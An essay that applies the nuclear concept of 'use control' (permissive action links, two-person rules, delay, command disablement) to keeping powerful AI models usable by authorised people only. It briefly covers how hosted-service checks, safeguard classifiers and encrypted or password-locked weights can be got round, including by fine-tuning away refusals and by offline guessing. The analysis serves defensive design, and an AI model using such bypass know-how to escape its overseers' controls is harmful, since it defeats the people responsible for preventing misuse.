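# Use control for powerful AI: letting authorised people use a capability while stopping everyone else

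## What use control means, and how it differs from control and security

Use control is a term from the United States nuclear weapons programme. It covers the measures that keep a weapon ready for prompt use when the proper authority orders it, and that stop or at least slow anyone else who tries to use it, even someone who already has the weapon. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar task. For example, a system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and its developer may want to give the engineers the full capability immediately and the criminals none of it. The nuclear programme has worked on its version of the problem since the late 1950s, with the advantage that a thief can't copy a stolen warhead the way he could copy a stolen AI model.

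The current definition comes from the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order that binds the laboratories, plants and contractors that design and build the weapons. The department defines use control as systems, devices or procedures that ensure timely authorised use of a nuclear explosive "while precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation". Because the definition includes procedures, an operating rule can count as use control, just as a coded lock does. The word "delaying" implies that an adversary with enough time may get through.

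This definition involves two kinds of failure. Deliberate unauthorised use is a malevolent act that leads to either a nuclear detonation that the national command authorities did not authorise or the theft of a nuclear explosive. Theft therefore counts even if the weapon never detonates. Denial of authorised use means that someone without authority does something that would prevent the weapon's authorised use or stop it from working as intended. This need not involve physical damage. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), a companion order of the same date, lists among the possible effects a mere perception that critical components are not functioning properly, so a saboteur could deny a crew the use of a working weapon by convincing them it is broken.

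The Department of Energy limits use control to acts that are both deliberate and malevolent. An earlier edition of its main order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015), left acts without malice to the safety, quality and surveillance programmes. A worn-out part or an operator's mistake can make a weapon as unusable as sabotage can, and the plain name for this is loss of availability.

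### "Control" and "use control" in the official documents

The Department of Defense uses "control" in several senses. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, treats "positive control" as one part of surety, along with safety and security. It also describes custody as responsibility for controlling a weapon's transfer and movement and people's access to it, and treats control of the weapon as inherent in that responsibility. In the department's phrase "presidential control", the word means the authority to decide. The department uses "use control" more narrowly, to mean the measures that facilitate authorised use and protect against deliberate unauthorised use.

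The nearest thing to an official contrast between control and use control dates from 1997. The Department of Energy's *Coordination of Draft DOE O 452.4* (1997) circulated a draft order that January which defined the two terms separately, in almost the same words. Both definitions survived into the order the department approved in June, *Security and Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (1997). Both terms meant systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorised use, but control was to preclude or delay "unauthorized use", and use control was to preclude or delay "deliberate unauthorized nuclear detonation". The June order counted theft, and the burning or detonation of a weapon's conventional explosive, as deliberate unauthorised use. The department did not say so explicitly, but the natural reading is that control covered those events as well as a nuclear explosion,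 while use control covered only the nuclear explosion.

The distinction faded in later editions of the order. The next edition, the Department of Energy's *Security and Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2001), kept "Security and Control" in its title, as did the 2010 edition. In 2015 the title became "Security and Use Control" and the separate definition of control disappeared. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) and the present order kept the new title. The military had used the term "use control" earlier. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) used it for measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use, which is close to what the Department of Energy called "control" a few months later.

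| Document | Term | Authorised use | Harm to stop or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 1996 manual | use control | allow | unauthorised use |
| Department of Energy, June 1997 order | control | allow, in time | unauthorised use |
| Department of Energy, June 1997 order | use control | allow, in time | deliberate unauthorised nuclear detonation |
| Department of Energy, 2015 order | use control | ensure, in time | unauthorised nuclear detonation |
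| Department of Energy, 2026 security and use control order | use control | ensure, in time | unauthorised nuclear detonation |
| Department of Energy, 2026 surety order | use control | allow, in time | unauthorised nuclear detonation |

There is no single official distinction between "control" and "use control", and the wording differs even between two orders that the same official signed on the same day. Still, the change from "allow" to "ensure" matters somewhat. A lock that allows use only has to open for the right code. Ensuring use means taking responsibility for the weapon working when the order comes. In 2015 the Department of Energy called this the only requirement unique to use control, and said the general surety standards did not explicitly capture it. The department assigned a programme to guard the supply chain for that purpose, because a tampered component could defeat a lock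 or disable the weapon.

Security is easier to distinguish from use control, though the two overlap. The Department of Energy defines security as an integrated system for protecting classified information, nuclear materials, weapons, components and facilities. Its 2026 surety order has separate standards for security and use control. The security standard requires measures against unauthorised access, intentional damage, misuse and theft. The use control standard requires measures against malevolent acts that could lead to deliberate unauthorised use. The Department of Energy (1997) already kept the two sets of standards separate. Yet theft falls under both, because the definition of deliberate unauthorised use includes it, and the Department of Defense manual of 1996 counted security among the means of achieving use control.

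### Security as the first factor, use control as the second

William Stevens, an engineer who spent three decades working to prevent nuclear weapon accidents and misuse, distinguished use control from physical security more clearly in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). (S2C stands for safety, security and use control.) He defined each part of surety as the probability of an unwanted event, so lower values are better. Physical security is the probability of losing physical possession of a weapon to someone who could endanger national defence. Use control is the probability that an adversary can produce a nuclear detonation given that physical security has failed.

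The two definitions fit together by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. An outsider who never gets hold of the weapon cannot set it off, so every unauthorised detonation by an outsider has to pass through a failure of security first:

P(unauthorised use) = P(security fails) × P(use, given that security fails)

Some invented figures show how much the second factor matters. Suppose an attempt to steal a weapon has a 1% chance of success, and a thief who has the weapon has a 10% chance of making it work. Then 0.1% of attempts end in a detonation. With the same security but nothing in the weapon to resist the thief, the second factor is 100%, and 1% of attempts end in a detonation, ten times as many. To bring that back down to 0.1% through security alone, the guards would have to cut successful thefts from 1% of attempts to 0.1%.

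Nobody should read such figures as estimates. Stevens offered the definition as a concept, and he warned that the risk depends on the threat, that analysts treat it through scenarios, and that these "cannot meaningfully" be put in terms of probability. The formula does not assume that guards and lock fail independently, because its second factor is conditional on the guards having failed. That factor therefore has to reflect how well the lock works against the people who got past the guards, and they are probably the best prepared. A lock that stops nine ordinary thieves in ten may stop only half of these, and the product in the example would then be 0.5%.

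The formula is most useful for thinking about insiders. A soldier who guards a weapon, or a technician who services it, already has access to it, so the first factor is 1 and protection depends entirely on the second. With the same lock as before, an insider's attempt succeeds 10% of the time, against 0.1% for an outsider's. The insider's chance may be even higher, since an insider may know how the lock works. In the January 1997 draft, the Department of Energy accordingly required use control measures that deter or delay "anyone who gains access to nuclear weapons", with no exception for people whose access was authorised.

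The history of American nuclear weapons supports the emphasis on people with access. Stevens recounts that in the earliest designs the fissile material was kept in a capsule separate from the rest of the bomb, in the custody of a civilian agency, so a soldier who held the bomb still lacked the part that made it nuclear. From the mid-1950s, weapons had their fissile material sealed inside them, which made them quicker to use but removed that obstacle. Use control became a serious concern at the end of the decade, when officials came to believe that stationing American weapons in other NATO countries created new risks of deliberate misuse.

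The Department of Defense classes two other measures against insiders as security. Screening programmes allow unescorted access only to people whom officials have examined and certified as reliable, which should reduce how often insiders attempt unauthorised use. The two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present during any authorised access, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. If an insider recruits the second person, the rule fails, and a lock inside the weapon is the remaining safeguard.

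### Always and never

According to the Department of Defense, people in the field use the term "always/never rule" for the requirement that a nuclear weapon always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. No weapon can meet either half perfectly, and engineers who have set numerical targets for the two halves have chosen very different ones.

For "always", Stevens reports that designers in the 1940s aimed for no more than one dud in 50,000 uses, because the country had fissile material for only a few bombs. In the early 1950s, when more material was expected, a joint committee relaxed the goal to one dud in a hundred. For "never", the Department of Energy requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per credible accident. The units differ, so the figures can't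 be compared directly, but the designers almost certainly feared a premature detonation more than a dud.

Those strict limits apply only to accidents. An adversary, unlike lightning or fire, might study the lock and come back with better tools. The department publishes no probability for deliberate misuse. It sets required delay times, which are classified, and concedes that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance nobody can guarantee. In 2015 the Department of Energy described the aim as making the likelihood as low as reasonably practicable.

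The two halves of the rule also conflict, because any lock that must open before a weapon can fire might fail to open. If a weapon works 99% of the time and its lock accepts a correct code 99.5% of the time, the two together work about 98.5% of the time. A second lock of the same kind lowers that to about 98%. Each lock may well be worth the loss of half a percentage point in reliability, but in war it could fail on the one occasion when the weapon is needed. The Department of Energy now requires its staff and contractors to check each control for harm to the other parts of surety and to document the trade-offs.

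A count of blocked attempts is a poor measure of use control by itself, because it doesn't show whether authorised people can still use the capability. Welding a weapon shut would prevent nearly all unauthorised use, but also all authorised use. Likewise, an AI service that refuses every request blocks authorised users along with everyone else. Delay matters too, because a clearance that arrives after the need has passed satisfies "never" (no unauthorised use) but fails the requirement that authorised people can "always" use the capability when they need it.

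### When delay helps

Someone with enough skill, equipment and time can defeat many locks. The Department of Energy defines delay as the effect of measures that impede an adversary from reaching a protected asset or completing a malevolent act, so delay applies both before and after a theft. The Department of Defense wants delay because it gives security forces more time to engage and defeat the adversary. Both departments also plan for guards failing at first. The second basic tenet of the military's security standard is to regain control of a weapon immediately if denying access fails, and the Department of Energy's programme includes measures for recapturing a weapon within a site and recovering one that has left it.

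It follows that a delay is worth something only if somebody uses it. Counting from the moment the adversary takes the weapon, a lock that merely delays prevents a detonation only when

time to bypass > time to detect + time to respond

Neither department states this inequality, but their account of delay implies it. Suppose a lock holds for 12 hours. If the guards notice the loss within one hour and recover the weapon six hours later, they have five hours to spare. If they notice the loss only at the next day's inventory, the lock will have given way long before they start looking. A stronger lock would help in that case, but so would a better alarm, which may be cheaper. The inequality also explains why the Department of Energy in 2015 wanted delay that "either is inherent in the design or does not require human intervention". After a successful attack, there may be nobody friendly within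 reach of the weapon.

For the strongest form of use control, the department asks its researchers to pursue technologies that would force a thief to remanufacture a weapon before using it. The thief would still have valuable materials, but bypassing such a control would take roughly as long as a weapons programme. It would therefore come close to "precluding" unauthorised use in the sense of the official definition.

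The response to a theft has to end the adversary's ability to use what was stolen. Recovering a stolen warhead does this, but an adversary who loses one copy of a stolen file may still have others.

### The same terms for AI

A powerful AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights therefore correspond to the warhead, and custody means holding and guarding the machines that store them.

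Most users never hold the model's weights. They use a hosted service, sending requests to the provider's machines, where the model runs. The provider keeps the weights and can inspect each request, refuse it, or close the user's account. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer gives up all three powers over those copies. Someone who steals unpublished weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads published ones.

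Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small amount of new data, that changes a model's weights and therefore its behaviour. Companies use it to adapt a model to their own work. It matters for use control because developers often train a model to decline dangerous requests, and a person who holds the weights can fine-tune it to behave differently. Some hosted services also offer fine-tuning, but the provider can check the data and the result.

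Authentication establishes who a user is, while authorisation determines what that person may do. A security tester might log in to a service with a password and a hardware key, under terms that let her probe only her employer's network. A criminal who logs in with her stolen password and key has defeated authentication. If she herself uses the service against a competitor, authentication has worked, but she is unauthorised for that request. Authorisation can also work without checking identity. A permissive action link, the coded device that keeps many nuclear weapons from arming, unlocks for anyone who enters the code, so the protection depends on who receives the code and when.

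Stevens's two factors distinguish these cases. For an outsider trying to steal weights, the first factor is the chance that the theft succeeds, and the second is close to 1 if the file runs on any suitable machine. A developer who publishes weights has chosen to set the first factor to 1. An account holder on a hosted service is more like the nuclear insider. The provider has deliberately given that person access without custody, so the risk depends on the chance of getting a prohibited use past the provider's checks. AI also adds a case that the nuclear definitions did not need to cover, because a warhead does not act by itself. A model working through a task with tools and network access may go beyond its permission without any human intending it, and "deliberate malevolent act" describes that poorly.

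The phrase "use controls" is already used in writing on AI. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers offer powerful models through a controlled interaction that keeps users from doing harm with the system and from escaping the limits by modifying or reproducing it. He used "use controls" broadly, for restrictions on how people may use a system, so a rate limit or a clause in the terms of service would count. The nuclear sense is more demanding, because the controls must also stop a person who has the weights.

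## How nuclear weapons are locked against unauthorised use

The United States locks a nuclear weapon against the people who hold it by withholding something they need, usually a code, until the President orders an attack. The engineering details are secret, but the government has publicly described the main steps and devices.

### From the President's order to an armed weapon

Under American policy, only the President may order the use of nuclear weapons. The order reaches the forces in a coded message, which the military calls an emergency action message or a nuclear control order. A crew then enters a code that unlocks either the weapon or the missile or aircraft that carries it. The weapon arms on its way to the target.

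Anyone sending a false launch order has to imitate a valid message. In a launch centre for Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile, the two officers on duty compare a code in the message with a sealed code from their safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes don't match, the order is not valid.

According to the Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines can't launch until they receive a code from outside. Bomber crews need an outside code for the circuit that prepares their bombs and cruise missiles for arming. Crews receive these codes only after the President has authorised the attack, so a crew acting without an order won't have the code it needs.

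At the last step, many weapons use a trajectory-sensing device that blocks the arming circuit until the weapon goes through the motions of a real launch or release, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight. The circuit therefore stays blocked if a stolen warhead is driven away in a lorry. The department counts the device as both a safety measure and a control measure.

The two-person rule applies throughout. Minuteman officers must open the safe together and turn their launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must also turn its keys together before the missiles can launch. If one officer in a thousand would join an unauthorised launch, random pairing would put two such officers together about once in a million pairs. The real risk could be higher because a willing officer can look for an accomplice, but the two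 would still lack the outside code.

In 1996, the Department of Defense described two separate chains of command for American weapons assigned to allies. NATO commanders authorised the allied unit to carry out the mission, and American commanders authorised the American unit guarding the weapon to hand it over. The guards transferred the weapon only when a valid order had arrived through both chains, so an allied crew acting on its own government's orders alone could not have obtained it.

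None of these steps protects against a reckless decision by the President, because an unwise but valid order passes every check.

### Locks on the warhead and locks on the missile

A permissive action link, or PAL, can block a weapon's launch as well as its arming until someone enters the code. The 1996 Department of Defense manual classed PALs as features of the warhead and two other coded systems as features of the larger weapon system. The Code Enable System unlocks the pre-arming circuits for bombs and cruise missiles, and the Positive Enable System must receive a code before an intercontinental missile can launch.

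The difference matters most after a theft. A lock on a missile stops its crew from launching it, but a thief who removes the warhead leaves that lock behind, whereas a lock inside the warhead stays with it. It therefore makes sense to put the strongest warhead locks on weapons that people move around or station abroad, and to rely more on the launch code for a missile in a silo or submarine.

The public record roughly fits that pattern. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists the American stockpile using open sources. It gives a PAL category for every bomb and cruise missile warhead, but marks the PAL as "unknown" for every warhead on a long-range ballistic missile.

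Both kinds of lock mainly prevent unauthorised use before the President gives an order. An analysis in War on the Rocks warns that the danger of unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when commanders need flexibility and the government most needs tight control. Once a crew has a valid code, the lock cannot stop them from using the weapon in a different attack from the one the President ordered, so other measures have to prevent that.

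### Wrong codes, tampering and capture

A coded lock is weak if a thief can keep guessing. The chance of guessing an n-digit code in k different attempts is

P(correct guess) = k / 10ⁿ

A thief who took ten seconds per attempt could try all 10,000 possible four-digit codes in about 28 hours. If the code has six digits and the lock shuts permanently after five wrong attempts (an invented figure), his chance of guessing the code falls to five in a million, however long he has the weapon.

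*The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, describes the first American permissive action links (PALs) as five-digit mechanical combination locks. The later Category D and Category F types take six or twelve digits and disable the warhead after too many wrong attempts. This limit protects against unauthorised users guessing the code, but a saboteur could enter wrong codes on purpose to stop authorised users from using the weapon.

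Other devices protect against people who try to bypass the code rather than guess it. A command disablement system lets a person make a warhead inoperable, without an explosion, by disabling parts that it needs. Guards who are about to lose a weapon can use it, but it works only if someone friendly is there to activate it. An active protection system automatically damages or destroys critical components when it senses an attempt to reach them, so a false alarm could ruin a good weapon. The Department of Defense notes that neither system is on every weapon.

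In the 1960s, before command disablement was developed, American troops in Europe had plans to blow up their stored nuclear weapons if an enemy was about to capture them. Stevens watched the exercises on a tour of the sites and was impressed by the troops' efficiency, but was later astonished by the damage a real demolition would do to the surroundings. Around 1970, a senior Pentagon official asked the weapons laboratories for a way to destroy selected critical components without setting off a weapon's conventional explosive.

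### Stronglinks and weaklinks

Some lock-like parts of a nuclear weapon mainly protect against accidents. Lightning or a burning aircraft could send electricity into a weapon's firing circuits. To prevent a detonation, designers enclose the critical components in a barrier that keeps electrical energy out. The real firing signal passes through a gateway in the barrier called a stronglink.

A stronglink opens only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Any other pattern makes it lock in the safe position. Designers choose patterns that natural events are extremely unlikely to produce, and the Department of Defense puts the chance of accidental activation from a natural source at far less than one in a million. Modern weapons have two independent stronglinks with different patterns. A person must supply the pattern for one of them, because the weapon doesn't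 store it. The other usually opens when the weapon senses the right trajectory.

A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier and the stronglinks. Designers therefore add a weaklink, a part the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early under heat or other stress. In a fire, the weaklink should fail while the stronglinks still hold, so that the weapon no longer works by the time electricity can get through the barrier.

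A stronglink's pattern has to be unlike anything in nature, but it doesn't have to be secret, as a PAL code does. Stevens makes this point about an early coded switch, whose pulses were a code "but not in a cryptographic sense". A stronglink won't work as a lock against an insider who knows the pattern, though it still protects against lightning.

| Measure | What triggers it | Result | Main purpose |
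|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | correct code | weapon can arm or launch | use control |
| Delivery-system code | code from outside the crew | missile can launch, or aircraft can prepare its weapons | use control |
| Limit on attempts | too many wrong codes | warhead stops working | use control |
| Command disablement | a person's decision | warhead stops working, without an explosion | use control |
| Active protection | attempt to reach critical parts | automatic damage to those parts | use control |
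| Stronglink | correct signal pattern | energy can reach the firing circuits | accident safety |
| Weaklink | heat or other stress | weapon can no longer detonate | accident safety |

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the American locks, insisted on separate hardware for safety and use control. Stevens explains that both kinds of device are open switches in the arming circuit, but they should close at different times. The safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to a target, while the use-control switch should close soon after the order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Using a single switch for both would mean compromising on when it closes.

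He gives an example from NATO. The F-4 fighter lacked the equipment to send a new bomb's safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be the latest practical point. The Air Force chose to bypass the safety device when it loaded the bombs, so the aircraft stood on peacetime alert with one of two safety features bypassed.

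The Department of Defense manual of 1996 called use control and safety "inseparable" in assessment, meaning that anyone who designs a lock must check its effect on safety. Engineers can do this and still keep the use-control and safety devices separate.

### How the locks came about

In the late 1950s, the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, including some for allied aircraft and missiles. American soldiers had custody of them, but sometimes very few Americans guarded a weapon that an allied crew stood ready to use. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites in December 1960 and was highly critical of what it saw. After taking office the following month, President Kennedy halted the spread of weapons to allies while officials studied the problem.

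The device that became the PAL started as a safety project. Sandia's engineers used sensors to keep missile warheads from arming outside a real flight, but a demolition charge placed by hand never goes through a flight that sensors could detect. One engineer, Donald Wilkes, had invented a switch that closed when it received a series of pulses from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory heard about the switch in a routine briefing in 1960, before going to Europe as the committee's scientific adviser. According to Stevens, Agnew realised on his return that the switch could also keep an allied crew from using a weapon until somebody sent the code.

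Many officers disliked the idea of fitting locks to nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given military needs. Three committees studied the question in 1961 and early 1962, and some of their work recommended no new hardware, on the view that guards and procedures were sufficient. The military also objected to the name "prescribed action link", which Sandia's engineers had given the device, and insisted on "permissive", which suggests a lock that lets soldiers act. *Assuring control of nuclear weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) is a book on how the links evolved.

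In National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (6 June 1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying permissive links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had laid out five options. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which cost $23.4 million and was expected to be completed in August 1964.

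In his memorandum, Wiesner distinguished four aims that a lock might serve. It could stop a single mentally ill person, meet the legal and political requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it. He thought each aim was harder to achieve than the one before. Existing measures already dealt at least partly with the lone individual. The available locks would probably be decisive against such a person and would deter troops, but they couldn't fully protect a seized weapon, so Wiesner wanted research into weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

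He also answered the objection about readiness. He thought the lock was too simple to make the weapon itself less reliable. The risk was that the code might not arrive, which he called a problem of communication and management. Commanders could hold the code at any level. If necessary, they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, and the weapon would be as ready as before.

If a distant headquarters holds the code, the lock works against both the guards and the allied crew, but a broken communication line could make the weapon useless. Giving the guards the code keeps the weapon ready, but then the lock does nothing to stop them. Elliott describes the same trade-off. If a single command holds every code, an enemy could put the whole stockpile out of action by destroying that command, but codes held far down the chain of command are easier to compromise.

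The programme moved quickly. The government gave it top priority in March 1963, in the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Sandia's staff went to Europe to help the military manage the codes and to fix unreliable batteries. Stevens recalls that this eased some of the extreme resentment among the troops, though some officers stayed resentful for years. Installation elsewhere was slower, and in 1974 the Secretary of Defense found that some short-range weapons still had no PAL.

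Stevens reports that specialists at the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, tried for about two weeks to open a prototype of the lock and failed. An engineer from the same Sandia division as the inventor then found a way to open it. Stevens took this as a sign that a tester's deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designer.

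More advanced locks were harder to specify than to build. When Sandia began serious work on them in 1963, nobody had defined which threats the locks should withstand or how a weapon should respond. Ordinary components have performance targets, such as surviving a given temperature, but these locks had none, so the laboratory set up a separate team to attack its own designs. The development projects were complete by mid-1965, but no customer was ready for the technology, and Sandia set it aside.

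### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

The best-known story about nuclear codes is that the code for Minuteman missiles was once 00000000. It comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a prominent expert on nuclear command. Blair said the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, feared its crews might not receive the codes in time, so it set them all to zeros. According to him, the launch checklist required crews to confirm that the zeros were in place until 1977. Elliott repeats the story as fact.

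The Air Force rejects Blair's claim and told a committee of the House of Representatives that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. This could mean that the code was never set to zeros, or only that nobody ever enabled a missile with such a code. The second might be true even if Blair was right about the settings.

Writers also disagree about what kind of lock was involved. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argued that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems". Elliott noticed that an eight-digit code doesn't match any of the commonly described PAL types. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Bellovin is probably right that the device wasn't a PAL in the usual sense,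 but that doesn't settle whether its code was all zeros.

Blair did the job himself and his account is specific, while the Air Force's denial is short and ambiguous, but the public evidence doesn't prove either side right. If Blair was right, the locks worked but would not have stopped anyone on the crew, because the people responsible for readiness had chosen a code everyone knew. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, quoted an exchange in which one writer blamed the generals' distrust of a complicated system and another replied that the real issue was availability.

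### Forces that relied on custody and procedure

Unauthorised use can also be prevented without locks, and Britain's missile submarines are the usual example. By public accounts, a British crew can launch without a code from outside the submarine. Britain instead relies on selecting the officers carefully, requiring several of them to act together, and keeping the submarine hidden at sea, where outsiders can't easily reach its missiles.

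Britain's reasons come from the "always" half of the always/never rule. It normally keeps one such submarine on patrol, and a surprise attack on London could destroy the government along with any code it held. If the missiles could not be launched without that code, losing it might disable the whole deterrent. The drawback of having no such lock is that a large enough group of officers on board could launch without permission.

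The United States Navy relied on similar arrangements for decades and was the last American service to adopt coded locks, in about 1996 or 1997. Crews of its missile submarines now need a code from outside the vessel. As a middle course, the military removed an essential component from some American weapons and stored it separately until a valid order arrived. As with a code, the person with the weapon lacks something necessary. But unlike a code, the component has to be kept near the weapon if the crew is to use it quickly, so an attacker might capture both.

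### What the locks depend on

These measures work because of four physical facts. The code can stay outside the weapon, so a person can have the weapon without having the code. The weapon can't work without certain parts, and an active protection system can destroy those parts when somebody tampers with it. A thief would then have to build or obtain replacements, which few groups could do.

Weapons are also scarce. A thief with one warhead can't practise on others, and he may lose the only one he has if he makes a mistake. This makes a limit on attempts effective. With five attempts at a six-digit code, he has five chances in a million. If he could copy the warhead, every copy would give him five more attempts, and 200,000 copies would be enough to try every code.

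Finally, guards can recapture a stolen weapon, so a lock that only delays the thief can be enough.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The main objection to using nuclear locks as a guide for AI is that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy them. A thief can experiment on one copy, ruin it, and start again with another. Destroying a needed part doesn't stop him if he has a backup, and recapture helps only if the authorities find every copy. Of the four physical facts, only the separation of the code from the protected object carries over readily to AI, since a developer can encrypt the weights and store the key elsewhere.

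Someone could accept these objections and still defend a limited comparison. On a hosted service, users have no copy of the weights to experiment on, and the provider can limit their attempts much as a PAL limits guesses. The comparison also works better for computer chips than for weights, because advanced chips are scarce physical objects and some researchers have proposed PAL-like locks for them. This defence is fairly convincing while the weights stay with the provider, but much weaker once somebody has an unencrypted copy and can find chips without such a lock.

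A second difference concerns the decision to authorise. A nuclear order is extremely rare and comes from one person, while an AI provider may handle millions of requests a day from people with very different aims. A PAL only has to check a code, whereas the hard part for an AI provider is often judging what the user intends. The nuclear programme also had to decide who should hold the codes, and how far down the chain, and a company faces the same question when it gives trusted customers access to a dangerous capability. The comparison therefore helps with deciding whom to trust, but not with judging individual requests.

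Nuclear weapons and AI models also differ in ownership. The US government owns every American nuclear weapon and can order changes to all of them, as Kennedy did for the weapons in NATO. Many companies in several countries develop AI models, and some publish their models' weights. Even a perfect lock on one company's model achieves little if a rival offers the same capability without one. A lock may still delay misuse when the locked model is well ahead of the others, but this benefit shrinks as they catch up.

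The public knows roughly what a PAL does, but the government doesn't publish how long a modern one would resist a skilled attacker. AI developers therefore can't cite the record of nuclear locks as evidence that a lock on a model would hold. They can still learn from the questions nuclear engineers asked about who holds the code, what happens after a theft, and whether the lock will open in an emergency.

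## What software alone can and cannot guarantee

A permissive action link works partly because the person holding the weapon can't copy it or safely take it apart. Someone holding an ordinary computer file can do both. The protection that a software-only gate (an access check that programs enforce without tamper-resistant hardware) can offer for an AI model therefore depends on what the user holds.

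A user of a hosted model doesn't have the weights and only sends requests to a machine that someone else controls. A user with a locked copy has the encrypted weights on their own machine but not the key. A user with a working copy has weights they can run, perhaps because the developer published them or because a thief took them unencrypted. Software can do a lot to control the use of a hosted model or a locked copy. It can guarantee almost nothing about a working copy, although cryptographers have tried several ways to overcome this limit.

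### What a check on a hosted service needs

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, set out what a software check needs before anyone should trust it. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mainly guarded the site and the communication lines, and cleared every user for the most secret material on the machine. Those measures do not protect against a malicious user who is authorised to log in, as a paying customer of an AI service is.

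Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, a device or another program, and compares it with a list of what that user or program may do. The list can take the form of a grid. An AI company's grid might look like this (the entries are invented):

| | Restricted model | Weights file | Access log |
|---|---|---|---|
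| Ordinary customer | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Vetted customer | send requests | nothing | nothing |
| Program that runs the model | run | read | add entries |
| Auditor | nothing | nothing | read |

A monitor has to meet three conditions. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can skip the check needs the same scrutiny as the monitor itself. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter the check can approve their own requests. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

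Anderson's example of failure was the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program needed the operating system's help to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

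An AI provider can probably meet the three conditions for a narrow check, such as whether an account may use a restricted model. The program that does the check can be short, and the provider can route every request through it. Judging what a request is for is much harder. Providers often use a safeguard classifier, a model that screens requests or answers, and nobody can completely verify a large trained model in Anderson's sense. It makes sense to keep the access check separate from the classifier, so that a classifier's mistake lets one bad request through but doesn't give access to the model's weights.

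Anderson thought that engineers could build a secure query system even on the computers of 1972, as long as users could submit queries but not write programs. A plain chat service is close to that. If the provider lets the model write and run code for users, it again faces the harder problem of securing a system that users can program, and the monitor has to cover everything the code might reach.

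Controlling access to a hosted model through software also requires secure buildings and trustworthy staff. Anderson's panel stated that the reference monitor depends on the system having identified its users, on guards and procedures protecting the machines, and on secure communication lines. Somebody who controls the server can copy the weights from its storage or replace the checking program with one that approves everything. An insider who helps to write or maintain the system could hide a way round the check, so the panel wanted cleared people to produce the security functions in a secure environment.

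### Guessing the code or removing the check

A guesser who gets five attempts at a six-digit code has a five-in-a-million chance of guessing it, whether the code protects a weapon or a hosted service that counts attempts on its own machines.

Suppose the guesser has a copy of the program that checks the code, and can test a million codes a second. He then needs at most one second to find the code, and half a second on average. The limit of five attempts no longer helps, because the count of wrong guesses is stored in his copy and he can start again from a fresh one. Security engineers call this offline guessing.

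The designer can slow an adversary who is guessing codes by making each guess require more computing. If one test takes a second, testing a million codes takes about 11.6 days on one machine but under 17 minutes on a thousand. This is delay as the nuclear definition uses the term, but the adversary can shorten it by paying for more machines.

A longer key is much harder to guess. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take roughly 10¹⁹ years. Whether this protects the model depends on what the key does. If the developer has encrypted the weights with it, the file is useless to anyone without the key. If the developer has instead supplied unencrypted weights with a program that won't start without the key, the key protects very little, however long it is, because anyone who has the weights can run them with other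 software that doesn't require it.

Some developers try to train the lock into the weights, so that the model performs badly without a password. That makes the lock harder to separate from the model, but whoever holds the weights can still change them.

### What happens after decryption or theft

Encryption protects a model from people who don't have the key. An authorised user needs the key to run the model, and once the weights are decrypted on a machine the user controls, the user has a working copy. Unlike the code for a nuclear weapon, which unlocks one weapon for one use, decrypted weights stay usable indefinitely, and the user can pass them on. The user's copy still runs even if the developer later withdraws permission.

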